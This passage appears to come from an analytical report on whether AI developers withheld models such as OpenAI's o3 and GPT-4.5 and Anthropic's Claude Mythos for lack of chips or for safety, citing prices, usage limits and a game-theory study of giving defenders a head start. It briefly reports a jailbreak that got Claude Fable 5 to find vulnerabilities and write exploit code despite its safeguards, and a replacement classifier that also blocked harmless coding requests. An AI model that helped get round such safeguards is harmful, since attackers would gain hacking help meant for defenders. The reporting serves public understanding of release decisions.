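Compute played a clearer part in Sora's end. OpenAI released Sora 2 in September 2025 with a social app that quickly topped Apple's App Store chart, but announced in March 2026 that it would close the product. In CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* (2026), the company said it had to make trade-offs on products with high compute costs. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* reports that OpenAI had already moved Sora's processors to a new model, code-named Spud, for coding and business products. Gizmodo's *Don't Get Too Attached to Any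 AI App*, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, likewise describes a choice between keeping Sora running and freeing its chips for the new model.

Sora was easy for OpenAI to give up because it was reportedly losing about $1 million a day, and its daily users had fallen from a peak of about a million to less than half that. With half a million users, that is a loss of $2 per user per day, or about $60 a month, three times the price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had dropped 45% by January. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) adds that the company was cutting unprofitable products ahead of a possible stock-market listing. OpenAI had enough chips to run Sora but expected to gain more by using them elsewhere.

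### The o3 that OpenAI showed and the o3 it sold

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated its reasoning model o3, which did unusually well on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy, but GPT-4o, a leading model earlier that year, had scored only 5%.

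The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested o3 on 100 puzzles that it had not published. At OpenAI's direction, it used two settings, one with 6 attempts (called samples) at each puzzle and one with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results, with costs that the foundation revised in December 2025:

| Samples per puzzle | Score | Tokens per puzzle | Time per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
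|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 335,000 | 1.3 minutes | $26 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 57 million | 13.8 minutes | $4,560 |

Each sample took about 56,000 tokens in both settings, so nearly all the extra computation went into generating more samples, not longer ones. Using about 170 times as many tokens raised the score by 12 percentage points. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the scores because OpenAI had not set a price for o3, and none of them shows what the tests cost OpenAI. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) records the first published estimate for the cheaper setting, $6,677 for a separate set of 400 public puzzles, or about $17 per puzzle and $60 per million tokens. In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to the much higher price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, which raised the estimate for the cheaper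 setting to around $200 per puzzle, according to Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*. It later switched to o3-pro's price, $80 per million tokens. The estimate rose about tenfold and then fell most of the way back, although the computation behind the result never changed.

OpenAI began selling a model called o3 in April 2025, but confirmed that it was not the model ARC Prize had tested. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), the new version scored 41% on the same benchmark at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles, mostly because it failed to respond or timed out, so ARC Prize did not count the result.

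Less computation explains some of the drop. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the version on sale did not offer the preview's level of test-time compute. A public service at the higher setting would have been hard to run, because a single puzzle, at 57 million tokens, would occupy the 72-chip rack in the earlier Kimi K2.6 example for more than two minutes.

But the two versions also differed in other ways. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but had not trained the later model directly on them. It had also adapted the later model for chat and trained it to handle images. Nobody outside the company can say how many of the lost points came from each change.

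The case is therefore evidence that cost kept customers from getting the most expensive setting. It is weaker evidence that cost kept the preview model itself off the market. The cheaper setting used a fairly ordinary amount of computation for a difficult professional task, and OpenAI was willing to sell expensive reasoning, as it later did with o3-pro. The company may simply have had a better product ready by April.

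### GPT-4.5: a rollout timed to a delivery of chips

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, to Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, and to developers through its API. Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, had to wait. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that the company was "out of GPUs". According to Futurism, he promised to "add tens of thousands of GPUs next week" and open the model to the Plus tier then.

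A few days later, Altman explained why even those subscribers would get access in stages. Admitting everyone at once "would have meant we had to launch with a very low rate limit", he wrote in a post quoted in TechRadar's *Sam Altman tweets delay to ChatGPT-4.5 launch* (2025). OpenAI had considered limiting everyone's use this way, but chose a short delay instead.

The price also reflected how much computing power GPT-4.5 needed. Willison (2025), in *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, compared it with two other OpenAI models:

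| Model | Price per million input tokens | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | $2.50 | $10 |
| o1 | $15 | $60 |
| GPT-4.5 | $75 | $150 |

A request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would cost 3 cents with GPT-4o and 75 cents with GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 needed more than 25 times as much chip time, OpenAI would earn less per chip-hour from it even at the higher price. Developers, who paid by the token, got access before Plus subscribers, who paid a flat fee, which also fits a high serving cost.

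In *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI called GPT-4.5 "very large and compute-intensive" and said it might not keep the model in the API because it had to balance serving current models against building new ones. Less than seven weeks later, OpenAI (2025) told developers that it would remove GPT-4.5 from the API on July 14 because a newer model, GPT-4.1, was similar or better in many important respects and had much lower cost and latency (the delay before a response). GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT for paying subscribers. Users on OpenAI's developer forum later reported that it had disappeared after the launch of GPT-5.

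Weak demand probably contributed, because GPT-4.5 was not clearly better than cheaper models. Testers preferred its answers to GPT-4o's in 57% to 63% of comparisons, but it scored only 36.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 87.3% for the small reasoning model o3-mini. GPT-4.5 did much better than o3-mini on one coding benchmark and much worse on another. In Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, said o1's stronger results were a sign that pre-training "isn't the optimal place to spend compute".

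GPT-4.5's rollout is the clearest early example of a chip shortage delaying access. Altman said that OpenAI was short of chips, said when more would arrive, and linked wider access to that date. OpenAI did not suggest that Plus subscribers were more likely than Pro subscribers to misuse the model, and it had finished its safety tests before anyone got access. The delay lasted only days or weeks. OpenAI's later withdrawal of the model from the API was a choice about how to use its chips, made once a cheaper substitute was ready.

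### The Olympiad model

In July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had achieved a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems. The model had worked within the contestants' time limits and without internet access or other tools, and three former medallists had graded its proofs for OpenAI. Wei said that the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for several months, and that GPT-5, which was due soon, was a different model.

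OpenAI described the system as experimental research and did not say that it was dangerous or that there were too few chips to serve it. That explanation is plausible, because a model that writes good proofs may still need more training and testing before it is a reliable product. The result is weak evidence about serving costs, since six problems require little computation in total even if a model reasons about each for hours.

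The announcement showed that OpenAI had a model that was better at mathematics than anything it was ready to sell. AI systems solved much harder problems in 2026, but at the time this was unusually direct evidence of a gap between internal and public models.

### GPT-5 and the "better models"

GPT-5 went on general release on August 7, 2025, and quickly strained OpenAI's servers. API traffic doubled within 24 hours, and a growing share of ChatGPT users chose the costlier reasoning models. Altman warned of "capacity tradeoffs" and published the order in which the company would allocate compute, which The Stack reproduces:

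1. Current paying ChatGPT users would get more total use than they had before GPT-5.
2. OpenAI would meet API demand up to the capacity it had already allocated and promised to customers, which left room for about 30% growth.
3. It would improve the free version of ChatGPT.
4. It would serve new API demand beyond that level.

Altman expected the situation to improve because OpenAI would roughly double its stock of chips over the next five months. The list put better service for free users ahead of some new customers who were ready to pay per token, so OpenAI was not allocating chips only by who would pay most that month. It may have expected free users to become subscribers, or wanted to keep them from moving to a competitor.

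About a week after GPT-5 launched, Altman told reporters at a dinner in San Francisco that OpenAI had better models, but "we just can't offer them, because we don't have the capacity" (quoted in Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*). This is the most direct statement by a leading developer's chief executive that a lack of serving compute kept better models from the public.

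Altman had reasons to emphasise the shortage. At the same dinner, he said that OpenAI should be expected to spend "trillions of dollars" on data centres, which would require outside funding. Willison (2025) quotes him as saying that most of the new capacity was for inference and that OpenAI made a profit on inference. The data centres would look like a safer investment if OpenAI already had better models that it lacked the chips to serve. The remark also drew attention away from GPT-5, which many users had found disappointing.

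Other evidence nonetheless makes the remark credible. The Olympiad result had shown a month earlier that OpenAI had at least one model with abilities GPT-5 lacked. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, so even a modest increase in computation per answer would have required many more chips. The promised hardware also seems to have arrived, since OpenAI's data-centre power roughly tripled over 2025, to 1.9 GW.

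However, Altman did not name the models or say how they were better. He could have meant a larger model, the Olympiad system, or an existing model that reasoned for longer. He also did not explain why OpenAI could not offer the models to a few customers at a high price, as it had done with GPT-4.5. "Capacity" also meant the compute left over after research. Epoch AI estimated that research used about half of OpenAI's compute that year, but Altman's list did not include it.

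The launch of Sora 2 complicates the claim further. OpenAI released the model and its app on September 30, about seven weeks after the dinner (*Sora 2 is here*, 2025). People with an invitation could make about five free videos a day. OpenAI had found chips for a compute-intensive new consumer product, so it could presumably have offered at least limited access to a better language model if it had valued that more.

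That autumn, OpenAI also announced data-centre plans with Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle, which Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* describes as a massive build-out. It released GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December. Customers got better models as the company added chips, as Altman's explanation would predict, but OpenAI would probably have released improved models in those months anyway. Outsiders don't know which models Altman meant, so they can't tell whether new chips or further development made these releases possible.

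## Claude Mythos Preview: safety or serving capacity

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model to date, and said it would not make the model generally available because of the model's skill at breaking into computer systems. Anthropic was also short of chips that month and was rationing access to the models it already sold. Some observers suspected that it was really holding Mythos back because it could not serve everyone who would want it. Anthropic denied this. Outsiders can test the two explanations better than usual because Anthropic published a long account of its decision and put a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, on general release nine weeks later.

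### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24. The model had shown signs of unusual ability during training, so the company first spent 24 hours checking whether it would damage internal systems. Anthropic had never before held such a review ahead of a model's wide internal use. In later tests, the model found zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, and exploited them without human help.

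Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) attributes the decision "largely" to these abilities. Attackers can also use a model that helps defenders find and fix flaws, and Anthropic chose to let defenders use it first. The card's explanation does not mention chips or cost, though "largely" allows for other reasons.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Amodei meets Wiles and Bessent at the White House*, Claude Mythos Preview produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) on the first attempt in more than 83% of cases. It was the first AI model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. The UK's AI Security Institute called it "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model previously assessed".

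Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Press reports put the initial number of organisations at 40 to 50. Anthropic also committed $100 million in usage credits to defenders, according to SoftwareReviews' *Anthropic's "The Briefing"*.

The model soon proved useful to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that an earlier model had found roughly 20 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, while Mythos had found almost 300 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*).

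Doubts about the model's behaviour seem to have mattered less. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as the best-aligned model it had trained, meaning the one that behaved most as the company intended. It rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low but higher than for earlier models, and warned that such a capable model's rare lapses could be very concerning. It also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk of catastrophe from new chemical or biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone.

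According to a footnote, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous models, did not require it to withhold this one. The decision could still have been about safety, because Anthropic weighed the risks of chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research under the policy and dealt with hacking separately. But the decision was discretionary, and outsiders have no published threshold against which to check it.

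### The case for a shortage of chips

Five days before the announcement, Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that Anthropic's server capacity was not keeping up with demand and that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages. A new model that many of those customers wanted to use would add to that demand.

The following week, Stratechery argued that Anthropic had good commercial reasons for limiting access, whatever it thought about security. Users were already complaining that Claude had become worse, and offering Mythos widely would have worsened the compute shortage, especially through subscriptions that do not charge by use. Limiting the model to a few wealthy companies avoided that opportunity cost. It also made the model harder for rivals to copy by distillation, which would help Anthropic keep its prices up.

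Ben Thompson, who wrote the article, did not dismiss the danger. He compared Anthropic's warnings to those of the boy who cried wolf, but pointed out that the wolf does come in the story. He supported using Mythos to fix software before attackers had anything similar. He showed that Anthropic stood to benefit from restricting the model, but not that it did so for that reason.

After the Mythos announcement, OpenAI drew attention to Anthropic's shortage of computing power in a note to some of its own investors. In it, OpenAI described its early spending on computing power as a key advantage over Anthropic. According to the Bloomberg report that Stratechery quotes, OpenAI said it had been "rapidly and consistently" adding capacity and had therefore kept up better with demand.

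In the quoted passages, OpenAI compares the two companies' capacity but does not claim that Anthropic withheld Mythos for lack of chips. OpenAI also had an interest in defending a building programme that critics considered too expensive. The note therefore adds little to what Anthropic's own rate limits had already shown.

At the end of April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials feared misuse, but they also doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own use of the model. The National Security Agency was one of the model's users. The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026) gives a similar account. The Next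 Web adds that Anthropic was considering raising more money, partly to pay for the infrastructure to run Mythos at scale.

If the officials were right, Anthropic would have struggled to serve 120 organisations, let alone the public. But the reports do not explain how the officials reached that view, and the administration was then fighting Anthropic in court over a separate dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than fifteen countries. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, places that announcement before the June launch of the next Mythos model. Either the officials had underestimated Anthropic's capacity or the company had obtained more.

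*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that by May 7, the accusation that Anthropic was disguising a capacity shortage as caution had grown louder. One reason was that the company's unreliable service had become a talking point across the industry. Another was that outside analysts had begun to question whether Mythos was as formidable as Anthropic had implied.

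That doubt was only partly justified. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It was less clear that Mythos had brought a practical gain in finding them.

### Anthropic's reply

According to Lee, Anthropic answered that safety alone had motivated the restriction. Amodei said on May 5 that compute constraints were not the reason for the limited release, according to *Jamie Dimon backs trillion-dollar AI boom, discusses Anthropic's Mythos risks*, PulseAugur's machine-written summary of an Axios report. He was speaking at an event in New York with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase.

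Amodei argued for waiting because software makers needed time to fix vulnerabilities. He told the audience that Mythos had already found tens of thousands, and that Anthropic had not announced many of them because "only a small fraction have been fixed". He guessed that other leading laboratories were one to three months behind Anthropic and Chinese developers perhaps six to twelve, which would give defenders roughly that long to fix the rest.

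On this reasoning, withholding Mythos protects people less as competitors release models that can give attackers similar help, unless those models' safeguards are good enough to stop attackers from using them. Lichtenberg notes that OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5, which performed almost as well as Mythos when the British government tested their ability to carry out a complete attack.

Amodei said more about chips in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), an interview with Emily Chang of Bloomberg. Bloomberg published it on June 17, but a photo caption in Egypt Independent dates the conversation to April 30, before Anthropic's first SpaceX deal and the launch of Fable 5. Chang asked about server strain and customers running out of tokens.

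Amodei replied that Anthropic had planned for compute to grow tenfold in a year, but revenue had more than tripled in one quarter, a pace that would multiply it about 80 times in a year. He did not think the company had bought too little compute "by any reasonable standard", and said that a firm with enough demand could always find more, though "it might just take a month or two".

That answer effectively concedes the shortage, while treating it as temporary. It does not say whether the shortage affected Mythos.

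According to the summary published with the transcript, Amodei also said that withholding Mythos had hurt Anthropic commercially. If it did, that would count against the capacity explanation, because a company with no spare chips loses little revenue by withholding a model, unless that model would have earned more per chip than the models it displaced. However, Amodei had an obvious reason to describe his company's restraint as expensive.

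The amount of compute that Mythos used that spring cannot show whether Anthropic limited the release for safety or for lack of serving capacity, because a few dozen organisations would have needed few chips either way. The $100 million in credits allows a rough estimate of how many. In November, Anthropic was charging $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for a later version, Mythos 5.2. At those prices, the credits would pay for about 960 million requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each. A single rack of 72 chips could process them in five to nine months, if Mythos were as large as the hypothetical 10-trillion-parameter model in the earlier calculations.

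Security work often involves much longer prompts. At 128,000 input tokens per request, the credits would cover only about 94 million requests, enough to occupy two or three racks for a year. Serving a million agents at once with the same hypothetical model would take about 2,900 racks. Mythos may be larger or smaller than that model, and partners could spend more than their credits. Even so, Anthropic could have increased the use of Mythos under Project Glasswing threefold or tenfold without approaching the load of a general release.

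### What the release of Fable 5 reveals

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Fortune (2026) describes Fable as a version of the same model as Mythos, built for wider commercial release. Mythos here means Mythos 5, an update of the Preview that Anthropic continued to restrict.

The release date fits both explanations, safety and serving capacity. By June, Anthropic had developed new safeguards and rented the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX. The nine weeks between the two announcements were enough time for either, and they match Amodei's estimate of how long it takes to find more compute. The terms of the release are more informative than its timing.

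#### Blocked uses

Fable's safeguards block or limit its performance in areas where Anthropic considers misuse most dangerous, particularly cybersecurity and biology. At launch, the safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the company's June announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

These restrictions suggest that safety concerns contributed to the delay. A company that was only short of chips would have no reason to restrict hacking and biology in particular, since a question about a virus takes no more computation than an equally long question about tax law. Blocking such requests frees few chips and frustrates legitimate researchers. But the restrictions do not rule out a chip shortage as an additional cause, because a careful developer would have wanted safeguards on this model in June whatever had delayed it in April.

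Someone also discovered a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that could have given Fable's users the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Fortune reports that the US government responded by imposing export controls on both models, which led Anthropic to withdraw them on June 12. The episode supports the view that safeguards were hard to build and worth waiting for, but it also suggests that nine weeks may have been too short a wait.

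#### Access to the unguarded model

The restrictions Anthropic still had in place in the autumn are better evidence. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model but differ in how much their safeguards intervene. On one set of scientific tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. But the public could use Fable, while only vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists could apply for Mythos.

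Answering a request should take about the same chip time under either name, so a compute shortage cannot easily explain why only one version was public. Mythos was not especially expensive by then, either. Its price per million output tokens was about a quarter of what OpenAI charged for GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and its input price was about a tenth. Anthropic even offered vetted users a faster mode at twice the standard price.

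As Anthropic added chips, it gave more vetted organisations access to the model without safeguards, but it gave the public only the version with safeguards. If the main obstacle had been that serving the model would take chips from other uses, the public should have got the unguarded model too. This is the strongest sign that Anthropic's concern about misuse was real. It is less direct evidence about April, when the company had fewer chips and a different version of the model.

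#### Launch limits

Other terms of the launch reflected the cost of serving Fable. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported the day after the launch that subscribers could use it within their plans for only 14 days. They would then have to buy usage credits on top of their subscriptions.

A developer would adopt this rule if the model cost too much to serve at a flat rate. Safety does not explain it, because someone who pays for credits can misuse a model as easily as someone who pays a monthly fee. Limited serving compute therefore seems to have affected the terms of general availability in June, as one would expect from Thompson's argument about subscriptions.

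The same rule weakens the argument that a compute shortage alone kept Mythos from the public in April. Anthropic gave ordinary customers no access, though it could have sold them the Preview by the token at a high price, under a tight rate limit, and kept it out of subscriptions. OpenAI had started selling GPT-4.5 on similarly restrictive terms.

#### The terms of Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing also does not fit well with a plan to earn as much as possible from scarce chips. Anthropic allowed partners to use Mythos only for cybersecurity and gave away much of that use. A plan to maximize earnings would let wealthy companies use the model for whatever they valued most, perhaps software development or financial analysis. Anthropic may have hoped for publicity and goodwill, which are also commercial benefits, but that is different from giving access to whoever would pay the most.

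Fear of copying had limited influence by June at the latest, because the release of Fable exposed most of the model's abilities to anyone who wanted to train on its answers. That fear may have mattered more in April, though limited access was not fully secure even then. The Star reports that Anthropic was investigating unauthorised access to Mythos, after Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access.

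Fear of misuse was probably enough to keep Mythos Preview from the public. The compute shortage probably reduced the revenue Anthropic lost by withholding the model, since it had few spare chips to serve it. The evidence cannot show whether Anthropic would have been equally cautious with ample spare capacity.

### The case for giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing rested on the idea that defenders benefit from having a powerful model before attackers do. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examined this idea with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. It used a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond. A laboratory decides how long a defender will have a new AI model before an attacker gets it, and the defender and attacker then compete over a small number of software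 flaws.

The laboratory can release the model to both sides at once, give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of rounds, or withhold it from both. The game lasts 48 rounds, each representing a week.

In each round, each side can attempt one step on one flaw. The defender must find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. The attacker must find the flaw and write an exploit, and can then attack every week. The attacker can also wait for the defender's patch and study what changed, which often reveals the flaw. The chance of success at every preparatory step except shipping depends on the AI model the player is using.

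Users take time to install a patch, so releasing one does not protect everyone immediately. Landolt and colleagues used an industry estimate of 63 days to fix a flaw, so in their model the share of protected computers rises by about 11 percentage points a week and reaches 100% after nine weeks. The damage from a successful attack is one unit multiplied by the share of computers still unprotected.

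#### Why the gap matters more than the level

A step that succeeds with probability p each week takes 1/p weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the estimated weekly chance is 0.31 for detecting a flaw and 0.26 for writing an exploit, so an attacker would need 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks, to be ready. With Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, the chances are 0.22 and 0.14, and the attacker would need 11.7 weeks.

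The defender has more to do. Using Mythos, it takes 3.2 weeks on average to detect the flaw, another 3.2 to write a patch, 2.7 to test it and one to ship it. The same arithmetic gives these results for one flaw:

| Who has which model | Average time until the attacker has an exploit | Average time until the defender ships a patch |
|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
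| Defender has Mythos, attacker has Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

When both sides move from Opus to Mythos, the defender becomes three weeks faster and the attacker more than four and a half, so the attacker's lead over the patch doubles from about 1.5 weeks to three. When only the defender has Mythos, it ships the patch about 1.5 weeks before the attacker is ready. These averages don't account for the possibility that the attacker studies the patch, and the last one depends on the defender keeping exclusive access throughout.

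The full game includes that option and lets both sides choose their best strategy. As the model both sides used improved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34. The defender's welfare, which is negative because it consists of damage and costs, improved only slightly, from −13.79 to −13.22.

Giving Mythos to the defender while the attacker still had Opus 4.6 raised welfare from −13.22 to −9.47, a 28% reduction in losses, and lowered the attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.26. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap between the two sides' capabilities matters more than the level they share. Withholding the model from both sides would not create that gap, so on their account limited access for defenders is better than not releasing the model.

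#### How long the head start should last

The laboratory's payoff is the defender's welfare minus a fixed penalty for each week that it keeps the model from the attacker. With two flaws and a weekly penalty of 0.05, the best head start for Mythos is 24 weeks. Compared with immediate public release, this head start raises the defender's welfare by 3.48 and carries a total penalty of 1.20, so the laboratory's payoff rises by 2.28.

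Because the success rates are uncertain, the researchers drew 150 sets of possible values for each of four successive releases and solved the game again with a single flaw:

| Previous model → new model | Share of draws in which a head start was best | Median head start | Average reduction in attack frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 87% | 25 weeks | 41% |
| o4-mini → Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 19 weeks | 32% |
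| Claude Opus 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 11 weeks | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Mythos Preview | 95% | 12 weeks | 23% |

The case for some head start is stronger than the case for any particular length. For Mythos, the best length rises from 12 weeks to 24 if there are two flaws instead of one. It falls as the cost of delay rises, and Landolt and colleagues had no public data to estimate that cost. They present the result as support for a strategy rather than a precise timetable.

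Anthropic's actual head start is hard to compare with these figures. Fable 5 arrived after nine weeks, but with safeguards meant to withhold the most dangerous abilities. Mythos was still restricted in November, seven months after the announcement.

#### What the model assumes

The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the success rates from benchmark results and the developers' system cards. Nobody measured the rates directly. Because one model played all five experts, their answers may share the same errors, in which case the spread of those answers would understate the uncertainty. By these estimates, Mythos is a much larger advance for attackers than for defenders. The chance of writing an exploit nearly doubles from Opus 4.6, while the chance of writing a patch rises by less than a third.

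The game also gives the defender perfect knowledge of the attacker's progress, which real defenders lack. Its attacker wants only to cause damage and ignores expense, so the game probably overstates the number of attacks. The calculations cover at most three flaws, while real security teams face thousands at once.

The game also leaves out competition between laboratories, which matters more for Mythos. In the game, the attacker has to use the older model until the laboratory releases the new one. Amodei thought competitors were only one to three months behind. If an attacker could get a comparable model from one of them after two months, Anthropic could not provide a 24-week head start on its own, however long it restricted Mythos.

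#### Where serving capacity would enter

The paper charges the defender a small cost per step to represent the price of running the AI, but it does not limit how many defenders the laboratory can serve. The game has only one defender, which receives the new model immediately and can use it in every round. A laboratory with few chips might supply only some of the organisations that need the model, and the rest would still have to defend themselves with the older one. The benefit of early access would then be smaller than the game predicts.

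A shortage would also lower the laboratory's weekly cost of delay, which is what it loses by keeping the model private. At 0.05 a week, a 24-week head start is clearly worthwhile. At anything above 0.145, it would be worse than immediate release, because the total loss over 24 weeks would exceed the 3.48 gained in welfare. A company with idle chips could earn a lot from a general release, so its cost of delay would be high. If its chips were already fully occupied, it would lose less by waiting and would choose a longer head start, even if it cared no more about defenders.

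## Releases limited at the US government's request in 2026

In June 2026, the US government intervened twice in the release of leading AI models. The Commerce Department applied export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few approved customers at the White House's request. Both companies objected, and neither cited a shortage of chips as a reason for the restrictions.

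### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

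Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The developer and the government then choose those partners together. The 30 days therefore come before limited access, not general availability, and the order does not set how long limited access lasts. A May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

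One clause bars reading this part of the order as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. According to an analysis in Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without authority from an existing law or a new one from Congress. The Congressional Research Service writes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that some of the order's tasks resemble those in a 2023 order that Trump had rescinded.

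### The withdrawal and return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, three days after launching Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a directive to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Gizmodo's *The Government Boot Is Coming Down on AI* describes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a federal licence before "foreign persons" could use either model. American users could legally have kept their access, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

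The letter did not explain the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic disputed that this had exposed the hacking abilities of Mythos. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though it also reported that the government's testers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong, both before and after the changes it made in response.

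Those changes centred on a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's output. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. On June 26, the government let a group of US organisations resume using Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

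Most subscribers could then spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable until July 7, after which they had to buy usage credits, much as at the original launch. The government decided when Fable could return, but the cost of serving it seems to have shaped the terms of access.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

OpenAI began discussing GPT-5.6 with officials before Anthropic withdrew its models. Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, then asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

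The officials cited security. An unnamed source told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that the administration wanted to be sure such models had adequate safeguards. Gizmodo, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had already shared a plan for a staggered release when Lutnick called its chief executive, Sam Altman. Lutnick advised against even a staggered release until other agencies had signed off.

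The preview began on June 26 with three models: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. Metz reports in *OpenAI limits release of new model under pressure from US* that the preview initially had 20 partners. Altman told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI described the process as sending names to officials and receiving feedback.

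Altman called the request "bad news" and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch that day. He considered limited previews in general "quite reasonable" but objected to this way of running one. OpenAI argued in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. The company had agreed to the request because it thought this was the surest route to a wider release within weeks.

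The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected that description: "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI made the models generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

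### What is known about timing and motive

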